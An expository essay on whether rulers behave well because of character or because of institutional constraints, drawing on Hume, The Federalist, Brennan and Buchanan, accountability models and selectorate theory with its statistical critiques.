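# Do Rulers Behave Well Because of Their Character or Because of Their Constraints?

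## The question and why it is hard to answer

Some rulers keep their people safe, fed and reasonably free, and others rob, jail or kill them. Political thinkers have two main explanations for the difference, the ruler's character and the ruler's circumstances. According to the first, how well a ruler governs depends on how good a person he is. According to the second, it depends on how many people he has to keep satisfied and who can block or remove him.

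Current research includes both ideas. Besley (2005), in *Political Selection*, observes that almost every major episode of economic change in the past 200 years is associated with key figures who came to power committed to it, but adds that institutions systematically influence who rises to the top. Braendle and Stutzer (2017), in *Voters and Representatives*, distinguish between how institutions reward and punish officeholders and how they affect who takes office.

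Everyday behaviour reveals little about character because nearly everyone lives under conditions in which an indecent person would behave the same way. People need their colleagues, customers and neighbours, and somebody could sack, sue, shun or arrest them. Most of the people we meet keep their promises, do not steal and help when asked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they have decent values and would rule decently. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest, or he may want the customer to come back, and watching him do it a thousand more times would not settle which.

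Psychologists call conditions like these a strong situation, one in which norms, conventions or rituals lead nearly everyone to behave the same way. In a weak situation, no such norm stands out and people behave differently. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares situations to the items of a psychological test. An item that almost everyone passes or fails does little to distinguish between people, and ordinary social life is like an item that almost everyone passes.

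### Four terms

Character here means the values and dispositions a person carries from one situation to another. An institutional incentive is a reward or penalty that attaches to an office through its rules and the people who can enforce them, so the next person to hold the office faces it too.

Dependence is the need for other people's work, obedience or consent to get what one wants. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the idea its standard form. Actor A's dependence on actor B rises with how much A wants the things B controls, and falls as A finds other ways to get them. A home builder depends on a loan agency to the extent that he wants the house and cannot borrow elsewhere. Emerson then equated power with the other side's dependence:

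$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}, \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Power in this sense is a relation between people, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. Subjects therefore have power over their ruler exactly to the extent that he needs them. A king who needs his generals must listen to them, but he can listen less once he can hire foreign soldiers.

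A check is another party's power to block, punish or remove a ruler. Emerson's definition covers much of this, since a ruler wants to keep his office and a parliament that can dismiss him controls whether he does. The two words are still worth keeping apart, because the people who hold a check have to decide to use it, and they may be too frightened or divided to do so. Peasants who work less under a greedy king, by contrast, restrain him without deciding to.

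A check also need not serve the public. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls A accountable to B when there is an understanding that A must act on B's behalf and formal or informal rules let B punish or reward A for how he does it. A dictator whose officers can depose him faces a check, but he is not accountable to the population if nobody expects him to act on its behalf.

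### Why a good record does not reveal a good ruler

The shopkeeper's problem has an exact counterpart in elections. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models a politician who either works or shirks in each period. His payoff from holding office is 1 if he shirks and $1-\kappa$ if he works, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. Out of office, he gets 0. Voters see only his performance, which is a noisy sign of his effort, and then either keep him or replace him with a new politician drawn from the pool. Some politicians are good types, who always work, and the rest are opportunists, who like office and dislike effort.

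Suppose voters start with a belief $\pi$ that the incumbent is a good type. Let good performance follow work with probability $p$ and shirking with the lower probability $q$, and let an opportunist work with probability $e$. After one good performance, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)\,[\,e p + (1-e)\,q\,]}$$

For example, if $\pi = 0.2$, $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$ and opportunists always shirk ($e = 0$), one good performance raises the belief from 20% to about 43%, and five in a row raise it to about 98%. If the prospect of re-election instead makes every opportunist work ($e = 1$), then $\pi' = \pi$. The belief stays at 20% however long the good record grows, because the record no longer provides evidence about character. Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*, find that across a family of election models,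 the more re-election pushes politicians to act as voters want, the harder it becomes to tell types apart by their records.

### Four explanations of bad rule

Bad rule has at least four possible causes, and people who argue about "character" and "incentives" often run some of them together.

A ruler may behave badly because the office rewards it. If a minister's party depends on bribes and the prosecutors answer to him, he gains by taking bribes and risks little, and most people with ordinary wants would do the same in his position. The early economic models of elections, as Braendle and Stutzer describe them, considered little besides such incentives. They treated politicians as interchangeable office-seekers who differed only in the policies they offered.

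A selection effect is a difference between rulers and other people that comes from who seeks and wins power. Caselli and Morelli (2001), in *Bad Politicians*, argue that less competent and less honest citizens have a comparative advantage in pursuing elected office. Part of the reason, as Dal Bó and Finan point out, is that an able person gives up a larger income to run for office than a less able one. Higher official salaries therefore tend to attract more competent candidates. Honest and dishonest people give up about the same income by running, but wider opportunities for corruption tend to attract the less honest.

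Besley put the balance into a ratio, which Braendle and Stutzer report:

$$\frac{\text{rents} + \text{wages}}{\text{public service motivation} + \text{wages}}$$

Rents are what an official can extract beyond his pay. Bad candidates are drawn to office by pay and rents, and good candidates by pay and public spirit. The more office is worth to good candidates relative to bad ones, the larger the share of good candidates who come forward. Raising pay always brings the ratio between these two values closer to 1, so it improves the pool where rents were the main attraction and worsens it where public spirit was.

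There is some direct evidence that power attracts the wrong people. In *Corruptible* (2021), the political scientist Brian Klaas describes a 2007 study that advertised for volunteers in two ways, as "a psychology study" and as a psychology study of prison life. The people who answered the prison advertisement scored far higher on abusive and power-hungry traits. Volunteering for a study is very different from seeking to rule, but Klaas also describes an experiment closer to public office. Students rolled a die 42 times, reported their own scores and earned more for every six. In India, where the civil service is corrupt, the students who cheated were more likely to want to join it, whereas in Denmark, where it is clean, the honest students were. If this reversal is general, bad people end up in office partly because the office is already corrupt.

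A third possibility is that decent people take power and the office changes them. In *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, a review of Klaas's book, Kling quotes Klaas's explanation that powerful people lose their inhibitions, care less what others think, and read other people less well because they feel less need to. Incentives could also explain that last change, since a ruler may stop attending to others either because power has altered his character or because he no longer benefits from attending to them. He should become considerate again once he needs people if only his incentives had changed, but not if power had changed his character. In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Klaas says both that corruptible people seek power more than others do and that power corrupts, and he notes that the two problems have quite different remedies.

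Finally, a ruler may mean well and still make mistakes. Braendle and Stutzer list competence, along with incentives and motivation, among the factors that determine how far politicians depart from what citizens want. A ruler who fixes the price of bread below the cost of baking it, so that the poor can eat, may force bakeries to close, though neither bad values nor a reward for ruling badly led him to do it. Kling raises a related worry about the public. He considers some of its economic views childish, so a leader who faithfully carried them out could do serious harm.

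### Changing the person and changing the office

One way to tell the explanations apart is to change either the ruler or the constraints and hold the other fixed. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), Fred Greenstein proposed changing the ruler, by asking how other available actors would have performed in comparable circumstances. If they would have done the same, the ruler's personal traits aren't needed to explain what happened. The other test keeps the ruler and changes the constraints. Publishers Weekly's review of *Corruptible*, for example, contrasts the reforms Leopold II of Belgium made at home, under oversight, with his barbarity elsewhere.

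| | Same office | Different office |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person** | *One ruler over time.* If the office changes people, he gets worse with the years. If rewards or selection explain bad rule, he goes on much as he began. If he errs, he may improve as he learns. | *One ruler under two sets of constraints.* If rewards explain bad rule, his conduct shifts when they do. If selection does, his bad character shows in both offices. If the old office changed him, the change follows him into the new one. If he errs, his aims stay the same and his mistakes vary with the job. |
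| **Different person** | *A successor under the same rules.* If rewards explain bad rule, he governs like his predecessor. If selection does, he governs differently only if he came from another pool or by another route. If the office changes people, he starts better and then declines. If the predecessor erred, conduct changes with the successor's competence and beliefs. | *Two rulers in two countries.* All four explanations allow for a difference, so the difference alone cannot separate them. |

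The "available" replacements in Greenstein's test, the people who could plausibly have taken a dictator's place, usually rose through the same system. If that system favours the ruthless, one ruthless man will follow another, and an observer who sees no change might attribute it to the incentives of the office when the cause was selection. A clean test would need successors whom nobody had selected. Dal Bó and Finan remark that, as far as they know, nobody becomes a politician by random assignment, and that researchers typically know little more than the names of the people who fail to win office.

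Researchers therefore look for chance events that come close to random assignment. One common method compares places where a candidate barely won with places where a similar candidate barely lost, on the assumption that luck decided the result. Dal Bó and Finan credit the method with transforming the field, but its results describe close races and may not carry over to other settings. It also can't be used to study rulers who never face an election. Evidence about them has to come from deaths, coups, constitutional changes and similar events, and other things may have changed at the same time.

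### Why the choice is not strict

Incentives work only through what a person wants, so how tightly a given set of checks binds a ruler depends partly on his character. A fine deters someone who cares about money, and the threat of losing office disciplines someone who wants to stay in it. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the opportunist works, when he does, because he values holding office. Emerson likewise defines dependence partly by how much a person wants what others control. Wanting nothing that others can give makes an ascetic hard to bribe, but it also makes a fanatic hard to restrain.

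Character shows most where incentives are weak. The best measurements of this come from ordinary workplaces. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* reports a meta-analysis, a pooling of many earlier studies, in which conscientiousness predicted job performance less well in tightly constrained occupations, such as operating nuclear equipment, than in loosely constrained ones, such as writing poetry. A later meta-analysis found the same pattern for all five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. These studies measured job performance rather than decency, and they didn't cover rulers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if rules and supervision suppress differences between people without removing them.

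Kartik and colleagues derive a political version of this. When effort is a small burden, performance is easy to monitor and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But under the same conditions there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, even in the long run, because voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a good reputation, which weakens the incentive to build one. When incentives are too weak to keep every opportunist working, all equilibria end with a good type in office permanently, because opportunists shirk and voters eventually recognize them from their records and replace them. The result assumes that voters can always dismiss the incumbent, so it does not carry over to a ruler whom no one can remove. It also assumes that types never change, which rules out corruption by power. The model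 shows that there can be a trade-off between discipline and selection. Braendle and Stutzer also find this trade-off in real institutions, where better prospects for selection often come with less control afterwards.

A ruler without checks faces about as little outside pressure as anyone can, so his behavior should depend on his values more than anyone else's does. We can also learn least about his values from ordinary observation, because almost everyone we have seen behave well was under some constraint at the time.

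People concerned with artificial intelligence have taken up the question because some of them propose making humans much more intelligent so that they can solve the problem of building safe machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It page *Why would making humans smarter help?* that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else. Their conditions include visible altruism at the outset and a well-designed institution, and they accept that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Critics reply that those motivations may hold only among people of roughly equal power.

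## The constitutional argument that no one should be trusted unchecked

People who design a government know very little about the character of its future rulers, since many have not been born yet. Several eighteenth-century political writers concluded that the designers should plan for bad rulers, even if the current ones seem good.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this conclusion its best-known wording. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), he wrote that anyone designing a constitution's checks should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. He thought that people protected only by their rulers' goodwill have no protection at all. Yet Hume did not believe that everyone is a knave. He found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and he offered two explanations.

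A constitution's designer can be right to treat an assembly as selfish even when almost half its members are not, for two reasons. First, people behave worse in groups than on their own. A man who cheats for himself risks his honour, but a man who cheats for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore the other side's objections. Second, assemblies decide by majority. If 51 of 100 senators vote for their own interest, the senate does what it would have done if all 100 had.

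Neither explanation covers a lone ruler, because he does not act as part of a majority. The case for applying the maxim to him has to rest on the harm that misjudging him could do.

### Virtue first, then precautions

Alexander Hamilton later repeated the maxim, and the National Constitution Center traces his words to Hume's essay. Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the proposed United States Constitution, under the shared name Publius. The essays rely on virtue more than their reputation for a low view of human nature suggests.

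Critics feared that a House of Representatives with 65 members was so small that it could become tyrannical. Madison replied in *Federalist, no. 55* (1788) that people are depraved enough to warrant some distrust but also have qualities that deserve confidence, and that republican government requires those qualities more than any other form does. He cited the Congress that led the country through the Revolutionary War. Its members met in secret, did not answer to the voters at large, and had the power to decide the country's fate, yet they did not betray it. This is some evidence that character restrains rulers, but it is weaker than it looks because the bodies that appointed those members could recall them at any time.

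Publius, in *The Federalist 57* (1788), says that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. Elections help to find such people. Gratitude to the voters, pride in the office and having to live under their own laws help to keep them virtuous. But Publius considers these ties very insufficient without frequent elections, partly because exercising power can erase the feelings with which a person entered office. He wanted representatives to face the next election before that happened.

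The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compare this to hiring a builder in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). A customer asks about a builder's reputation and would not hire him if he seemed likely to cheat. Once the customer has chosen someone he trusts, he still has a lawyer draw up the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case the builder turns out to be one. Similarly, a citizen can consistently vote for a candidate she admires and still want courts that can overrule him.

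### Written limits need someone to enforce them

The American states had already tried writing down what each branch of government could do. Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), called such limits "parchment barriers" and used Virginia and Pennsylvania to show that they fail. Virginia's constitution expressly separated the legislature, the executive and the judiciary, but the judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. In Emerson's terms, this gave the legislature power over them, and they could not resist when it took over their work. In Pennsylvania, a council that met in 1783 and 1784 to review the government's conduct found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to jury trial and altered judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

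Madison's remedy, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), was to give the members of each branch both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. The means include a veto and a salary that the other branches cannot cut. The motive comes from the officeholder's own ambition, the same trait that makes him dangerous. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. A president who likes being powerful will defend the powers of the presidency against the legislature, even if he does not care about liberty.

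### When checks are worth their cost

Checks also have a drawback, because a parliament that can block a bad ruler can also block a good one. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a balanced-budget rule, which would stop politicians from running up debts for their own advantage but might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy.

Some simple arithmetic shows how confident one must be in a ruler before checks stop being worthwhile. Let $L$ be the harm that a bad ruler does when nothing stops him, $G$ the loss to a good ruler's subjects when checks hold him back, and $q$ the chance that the ruler is good. If checks prevent all of a bad ruler's harm, they pay when

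$$(1-q)L > qG, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If a bad unchecked ruler does 20 times as much harm as checks do under a good one, then $L = 20G$ and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Someone who believed nine out of ten rulers would govern well without checks should still want them. Hume's maxim can therefore be sound advice for designing a constitution even if most people are decent.

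Real checks stop only a share $s$ of the harm, so $sL$ replaces $L$ in the formula. Each entry in the table is the chance of a good ruler above which checks are no longer worthwhile.

| Harm from a bad ruler, relative to the cost of checks under a good one | Checks stop all the harm | Checks stop half | Checks stop a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 5 times | 83% | 71% | 33% |
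| 20 times | 95% | 91% | 67% |
| 100 times | 99% | 98% | 91% |

The argument thus depends on how much more harm a bad ruler does than checks do by hampering a good one, and on how well the checks work. If a bad ruler does no more harm than this, even perfect checks are worthwhile only if bad rulers are at least as likely as good ones. When no one enforces written limits, $s$ is near zero, and the limits justify giving up almost none of the good a ruler could do.

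### Why the harm may be lopsided

Brennan and Buchanan argue that people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better than average do good. They illustrate this with monopolies. A monopolist who raises his price sells less, and some customers who would have paid more than the good cost to make go without it. When demand is a straight line, the resulting loss is a triangle whose area grows with the square of the shortfall in output:

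$$W = c\,(x_c - x)^2$$

Here $x_c$ is output under competition, $x$ is actual output and $c$ is a constant that depends on the slope of demand. Suppose half of all monopolists maximize profit and produce 10 units too few, while the other half are public-spirited and produce the competitive amount. The average shortfall is 5 units. An economist who assumed that every monopolist fell short by 5 units would estimate a loss of $25c$ each. In fact half of them cause a loss of $100c$ and half cause none, so the average loss is $50c$. To get $50c$ while treating all monopolists alike, the economist would have to assume a shortfall of about 7.1 units each, which is larger than the average of 5.

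Brennan and Buchanan conclude that a designer should assume somewhat worse behaviour than the record shows, even if he is not especially averse to risk. The example supports a modest version of that claim, since squaring the shortfall doubles the estimated loss, far below a ratio of 20 to 1. The example also treats government as a supplier of ordinary goods, whereas the worst things rulers do are killing and imprisoning people. Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, rejects the argument from increasing costs, along with the other existing defences of assuming self-interest in constitutional design.

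A more direct reason to expect a large ratio is that a good ruler whose reform fails in parliament can often try again the next year, while a bad ruler's killings are irreversible. Without checks, a bad ruler can also keep himself in office. This reason is weaker in a very poor or collapsing country, where delay also kills people and $G$ may be large.

Selection effects may also make the chance $q$ lower than our everyday experience of people suggests. Brennan and Buchanan compare political office to a monopoly sold at auction, where whoever means to exploit it most fully will be among the highest bidders. The relevant $q$ is the share of good people among those who win power, a share that economists have tried to measure for autocrats.

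### Do rules written for knaves produce knaves?

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that checks do not change people's character, but laws that treat people as selfish may make them more so. Bowles (2005) places the assumption in a tradition that includes Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* described a society in which even the worst people did something for the common good. On this view, if laws can make selfishness serve the common good, their designer need not worry about virtue.

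Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that distrustful public laws risk destroying the good will of citizens and politicians towards the state. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two ways this could happen. People who feel controlled have less need of their own reasons for acting well, because the outside pressure is reason enough. They may also feel that the rule-makers do not recognize their good will, and lose some of it. Rules that people experience as supportive should instead strengthen their own reasons for acting well.

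Substantial laboratory evidence supports the basic effect. Frey and colleagues cite work in asylums, where paying patients to make their beds or clean their rooms made them less willing to do so unpaid. They also cite a large 1999 meta-analysis that found the effect robust under specified conditions. The economist Samuel Bowles cites six day-care centres in Haifa, where more parents collected their children late after the centres began fining them for it. Frey and Jegen (2001) surveyed the field and concluded that such effects can, in specific cases, outweigh the ordinary effect of a reward or penalty.

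The evidence that bears most directly on constitutions comes from Swiss tax returns. Frey and colleagues compared the country's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, controlling for income, tax rates, audits and fines. In cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, while in purely representative cantons it was 4 points above. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of fines had a statistically significant effect.

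These figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about unchecked rulers. The study looked at taxpayers, and constitutions were not assigned to cantons at random, so cantons that were already public-spirited may have been more likely to adopt direct democracy. A referendum is also a check on politicians, because it lets citizens overrule their representatives. The "trusting" cantons therefore trusted voters more by giving politicians less freedom. To support the theory for rulers, a study would have to show that politicians behave better when fewer people can stop them.

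In laboratory experiments on contracts, Bohnet, Frey and a co-author found that people kept their agreements when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness, while medium enforcement discouraged it without being strong enough to make people comply. If rulers respond in the same way, partial checks could be worse than either trust or firm control.

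How much virtue would checks have to destroy before they did more harm than good? Suppose they reduce the chance of a good ruler from $q$ to $q-d$, and that a ruler they spoil behaves just like any other bad one. The expected loss with checks is then

$$(1-q+d)(1-s)L + (q-d)G$$

and without them it is $(1-q)L$. Take $L = 20G$ and $q = 0.8$, so that the expected loss without checks is $4G$. If checks stop three quarters of a bad ruler's harm, they would have to corrupt about 69% of the good rulers before they made things worse. If they stop only half the harm, corrupting 17% would be enough. The objection is therefore weak against strong checks and serious against leaky ones.

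Brennan and Buchanan think that checks can also protect virtue. In one of their examples, mildly altruistic people cooperate only if they expect about 90% of the people they deal with to do the same, because otherwise the selfish few take advantage of them. A rule that restrains the selfish lets the others be generous without that risk. Frey accepts that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but he wants it to convey trust as well. Publius had some of this in mind when he described election as a mark of honour that makes a representative grateful to the people who can dismiss him.

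### Who does the checking

A constitution based on Hume's maxim still needs people who are strong enough and willing to resist a ruler. Madison admitted that the branches of government could not have equal power to defend themselves. In a republic the legislature predominates, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would solve the problem, because a timid president might fail to use it and a treacherous one might abuse it.

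Hume saw the same imbalance in Britain. The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have taken the Crown's powers one by one. He thought it held back because the Crown had so many offices to give away that most members would lose by taking them. He granted that opponents called this patronage corruption, but defended it as necessary to the balance. But he also said that the Crown needed the help of the honest and disinterested members, so his example of a working check relied partly on character. It also relied on the monarch's character, because the same powers could be too great for an ambitious and able king and too small for a weak one.

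Madison argued against relying on a good king, instead of rival branches, to protect people from one another. He called this a "precarious security" because a ruler independent of society may side with an unjust majority, or turn against both the majority and the minority.

Hume and Madison both assumed that no one is so much stronger than other people that he cannot be resisted. Hume wrote in *On Government* that authority can never become "quite entire and uncontroulable" in any constitution. Madison thought that even the strongest individuals in a state of nature would accept a government that protects the weak, because they could not be sure of their own safety. If a ruler were too strong to resist, there would still be good reason to check him, but nobody could.

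The power to resist a ruler is no help if those who have it would rather join him. If every officeholder is a knave, the president, senators and judges might do better by sharing the spoils than by guarding against one another. Madison thought such a conspiracy improbable because different people chose the members of each branch, and all of them answered to the public. He also counted on the state legislatures, which had reasons to watch the federal government and ways to oppose it. When Publius asked what would stop representatives from exempting themselves from their own laws, he appealed above all to the vigilant spirit of the American people. How much a ruler must spend to buy off everyone who could resist depends heavily on how many of them there are, and selectorate theory starts from that number.

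## Selectorate theory and its tests

Every ruler needs supporters to stay in power, whether millions of voters or a dozen generals. Selectorate theory predicts how a ruler will govern from the number of supporters he needs and the number of people who could replace them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that all leaders want to stay in power and, once that is secure, to control as much of the government's revenue as possible. This is close to Hume's assumption that everyone is a knave. Because the theory gives all rulers the same motives, it has to explain any difference between them by their circumstances.

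In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) divide a country into nested groups. The selectorate ($S$) consists of the residents who have a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining his supporters. The winning coalition ($W$) is the part of the selectorate whose support he must keep to stay in office. Both groups are large in a democracy and small in a military junta. A one-party state may have a large selectorate, such as the whole party membership, but a small winning coalition.

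The leader can reward his supporters with public or private goods. Public goods, such as national security or access to health care, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as a monopoly or an opportunity to take bribes, go only to members of the coalition. Whatever he has left after paying for both is his discretionary budget.

Private goods cost more when more people receive them, whereas a public good costs the same however many supporters enjoy it. A leader with ten supporters can make each of them rich. The same money split among five million supporters would give each very little, and they might prefer good hospitals. Leaders with larger coalitions should therefore spend more of their money on public goods, even if they care no more about the public than other leaders do.

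### Why supporters accept less than a rival offers

The size of the selectorate matters because supporters think about their future. A challenger trying to win over some of the leader's supporters can offer to spend the government's entire revenue on his backers immediately, and they have reason to believe him because he needs them to win. However, he cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Once in office, he will rebuild his coalition from the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that every member of the selectorate has the same chance, $W/S$, of being in that coalition.

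The current leader's supporters already know that they are among his favourites. If he needs 10 people out of 1,000 to stay in power, a supporter who defects has a 1% chance of a lasting place in the next coalition, compared with 50% if he needs 500. Supporters in the smaller coalition have much more to lose by defecting, so they stay loyal for a smaller reward. A dictator can gain by admitting more people to the selectorate, because each newcomer could replace a current supporter.

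### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows how large these effects can be. It fixes revenue at $R$ in each period and omits the full model's taxes and revolts. Supporters value an amount $x$ of the public good and $g$ of the private good at $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{g}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. A unit of the public good costs $p$. A unit of the private good costs $W$, because every member of the coalition must receive one.

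The leader gets the most satisfaction for his money when another coin spent on either good would please his supporters equally:

$$\frac{1}{2p\sqrt{x}} = \frac{1}{2W\sqrt{g}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{x}}{\sqrt{g}} = \frac{W}{p}$$

It follows that he spends $W/p$ times as much on the public good, $px$, as on the private good, $Wg$. The public share of his spending is therefore

$$q = \frac{W}{W+p}$$

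The public good also provides the same share $q$ of each supporter's satisfaction, and total satisfaction grows with the square root of total spending.

Let $v$ be the satisfaction the leader provides in each period, and $V$ the satisfaction a challenger could provide by spending the whole revenue. Each period counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, so a supporter who stays receives $v/(1-\delta)$ in all. One who defects receives $V$ once and then lives under a new leader who spends as the old one did. He will certainly enjoy the public good but has only a $W/S$ chance of the private good, so on average he keeps a fraction $k$ of the old satisfaction:

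$$k = q + (1-q)\frac{W}{S} = \frac{W}{S} + \left(1-\frac{W}{S}\right)q$$

The leader survives as long as staying is worth at least as much as defecting:

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; V + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,k v$$

He has no reason to pay more than this requires, so $v/V = (1-\delta)/(1-\delta k)$. Since satisfaction grows with the square root of spending, the share of revenue he must spend is the square of that ratio:

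$$\left[\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta k}\right]^2$$

The table uses $p = 100$ and $\delta = 0.5$.

| Winning coalition | Selectorate | Public share of spending | Revenue he must spend | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| 10 | 20 | 9% | 47% | 53% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 83% | 85% | 15% |

The first two rows have coalitions of the same size, but supporters in the second have a 50% chance of joining the next coalition, so the leader has to give them more. If revenue is 1,000, the leader in the first row gives each supporter about 25 units of private goods and the whole country 0.25 units of the public good. The leader in the last row gives each supporter 0.28 units of private goods and the country 7.1 units of the public good.

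The numbers are only illustrative and depend heavily on how much people value the future. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the leader with 10 supporters out of 1,000 spends about 1% of revenue, and the leader with 500 spends about 33%. If $\delta$ is 0, so that supporters care only about today, both leaders must spend everything.

### The money that character controls

The theory explains why a ruler with a small coalition can steal, but the prediction that he will steal depends on assuming he wants the money. The survival condition does not determine how he uses his discretionary budget. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention two uses in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, personal enrichment and pet policy projects. A pet project could be a palace or a vaccination campaign.

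In the first row of the table, the ruler must provide 0.25 units of the public good and has 723 of his 1,000 left. A generous ruler who spent all of that on the public good would raise the supply to about 7.5 units, which is 30 times what a selfish ruler would provide and slightly more than the leader in the last row must provide. With a coalition of 500, replacing a selfish ruler with a generous one would raise the supply only from 7.1 to 8.6 units, or by about a fifth. In selectorate theory, therefore, character matters most in countries where rulers have the least incentive to provide public goods.

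The full model gives two reasons to think a generous ruler would have less freedom than this. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat unspent revenue as a measure of how secure a leader is, so a ruler who gives it all away has less in reserve when a rival appears. They also count freedom of assembly and a free press as public goods that help citizens organise a revolt. Building clinics is therefore less risky for a well-meaning dictator than allowing demonstrations.

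### Revenue that does not need citizens' work

Supporters are not the only people a ruler depends on, because somebody has to produce what he taxes. In the full model his revenue is

$$R + N\,r\,f(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of residents, $r$ the tax rate and $f(x)$ what each of them produces, which rises with the supply of public goods. $R$ is now revenue that requires little work from citizens, such as oil income or foreign aid. A ruler without oil has to keep people healthy and informed enough to work productively, even if no ordinary citizen belongs to his coalition. In Emerson's terms, this gives them some power over him.

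Oil also changes how a ruler responds when people threaten to revolt. He can provide more public goods to give them less reason to rebel, or suppress freedoms to make it harder for them to organise. In statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments under revolutionary pressure tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had plenty of unearned revenue, such as oil income. Governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. A ruler's need for citizens' work therefore seems to give them some protection even when they have no say in choosing him. The formula for supporters, however, does not apply to a ruler with no coalition at all.

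### Do large coalitions have to produce public goods?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's central prediction rests on modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, leaders with large coalitions may provide club goods instead of public goods. Many people can share a club good, but the leader can exclude outsiders, as with a clinic that treats only members of the ruling party.

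In the worked example, suppose the leader with 500 supporters out of 1,000 can restrict the public good to those 500 and saves a little money by doing so. The other half of the selectorate and everyone outside it then get nothing. A defector now risks losing everything, so $k$ falls from 0.92 to 0.5 and the leader needs to spend only about 44% of revenue instead of 85%.

Arena and Nicoletti still think coalition size matters, but their objection weakens the inference that a ruler who needs many people will treat everyone well. A ruler who needs half the country has a reason to look after that half. The rest have to rely on his wish to help them, or on goods that are hard to withhold from them, such as clean air or national defence.

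### The cross-country evidence

The 2003 book tested the theory with regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. Its measures of $W$ and $S$ came mostly from parts of Polity, a standard rating of how democratic countries are. The book describes these measures as "crude and primitive", as Clarke and Stone (2006) note in a long early version of their critique, but it still found large differences between countries with small and large coalitions. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a 20% to 40% reduction in illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy. Larger coalitions were also associated with more government spending, economic growth and civil liberties.

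In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) re-ran the regressions in the book's two core chapters and found a statistical error. Because $W$ came from a democracy rating, the two had a correlation of 0.8, so showing that $W$ mattered in its own right required controlling for democracy. But the book controlled only for the part of the democracy rating that $W$ and $S$ could not predict, a technique called residualization. Everything that $W$ and democracy had in common therefore counted as an effect of $W$.

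Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for $W$ as leaving democracy out altogether. With one control variable $d$, the estimate comes out as

$$\hat\beta_W = \beta_W + \gamma\,\beta_d$$

$\beta_W$ is the association between $W$ and the outcome when $d$ is held fixed, $\beta_d$ is the association between $d$ and the outcome, and $\gamma$ is how much $d$ rises with $W$. For national savings, the book reported an effect of 12.6. The error on democracy contributed about −7.8 to this and the same error on income contributed 23.0, for a total of 15.2. The corrected estimate is −2.6, not statistically distinguishable from zero. For government spending, the estimate went from 2.3 to −4.5, so countries with larger coalitions spent significantly less once democracy and income were properly held fixed.

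Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone checked, 28 lost their statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The estimated effect on illiteracy had been about three times too large. The estimated effect on life expectancy had been more than four times too large, and the corrected effect is at most a little over three years. In their 2006 version, they also tried measures derived from the work of the political scientist G. Bingham Powell and again found no support for the theory.

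In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion drawn from it. Their new tests dropped the technique and controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size ($W$). Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

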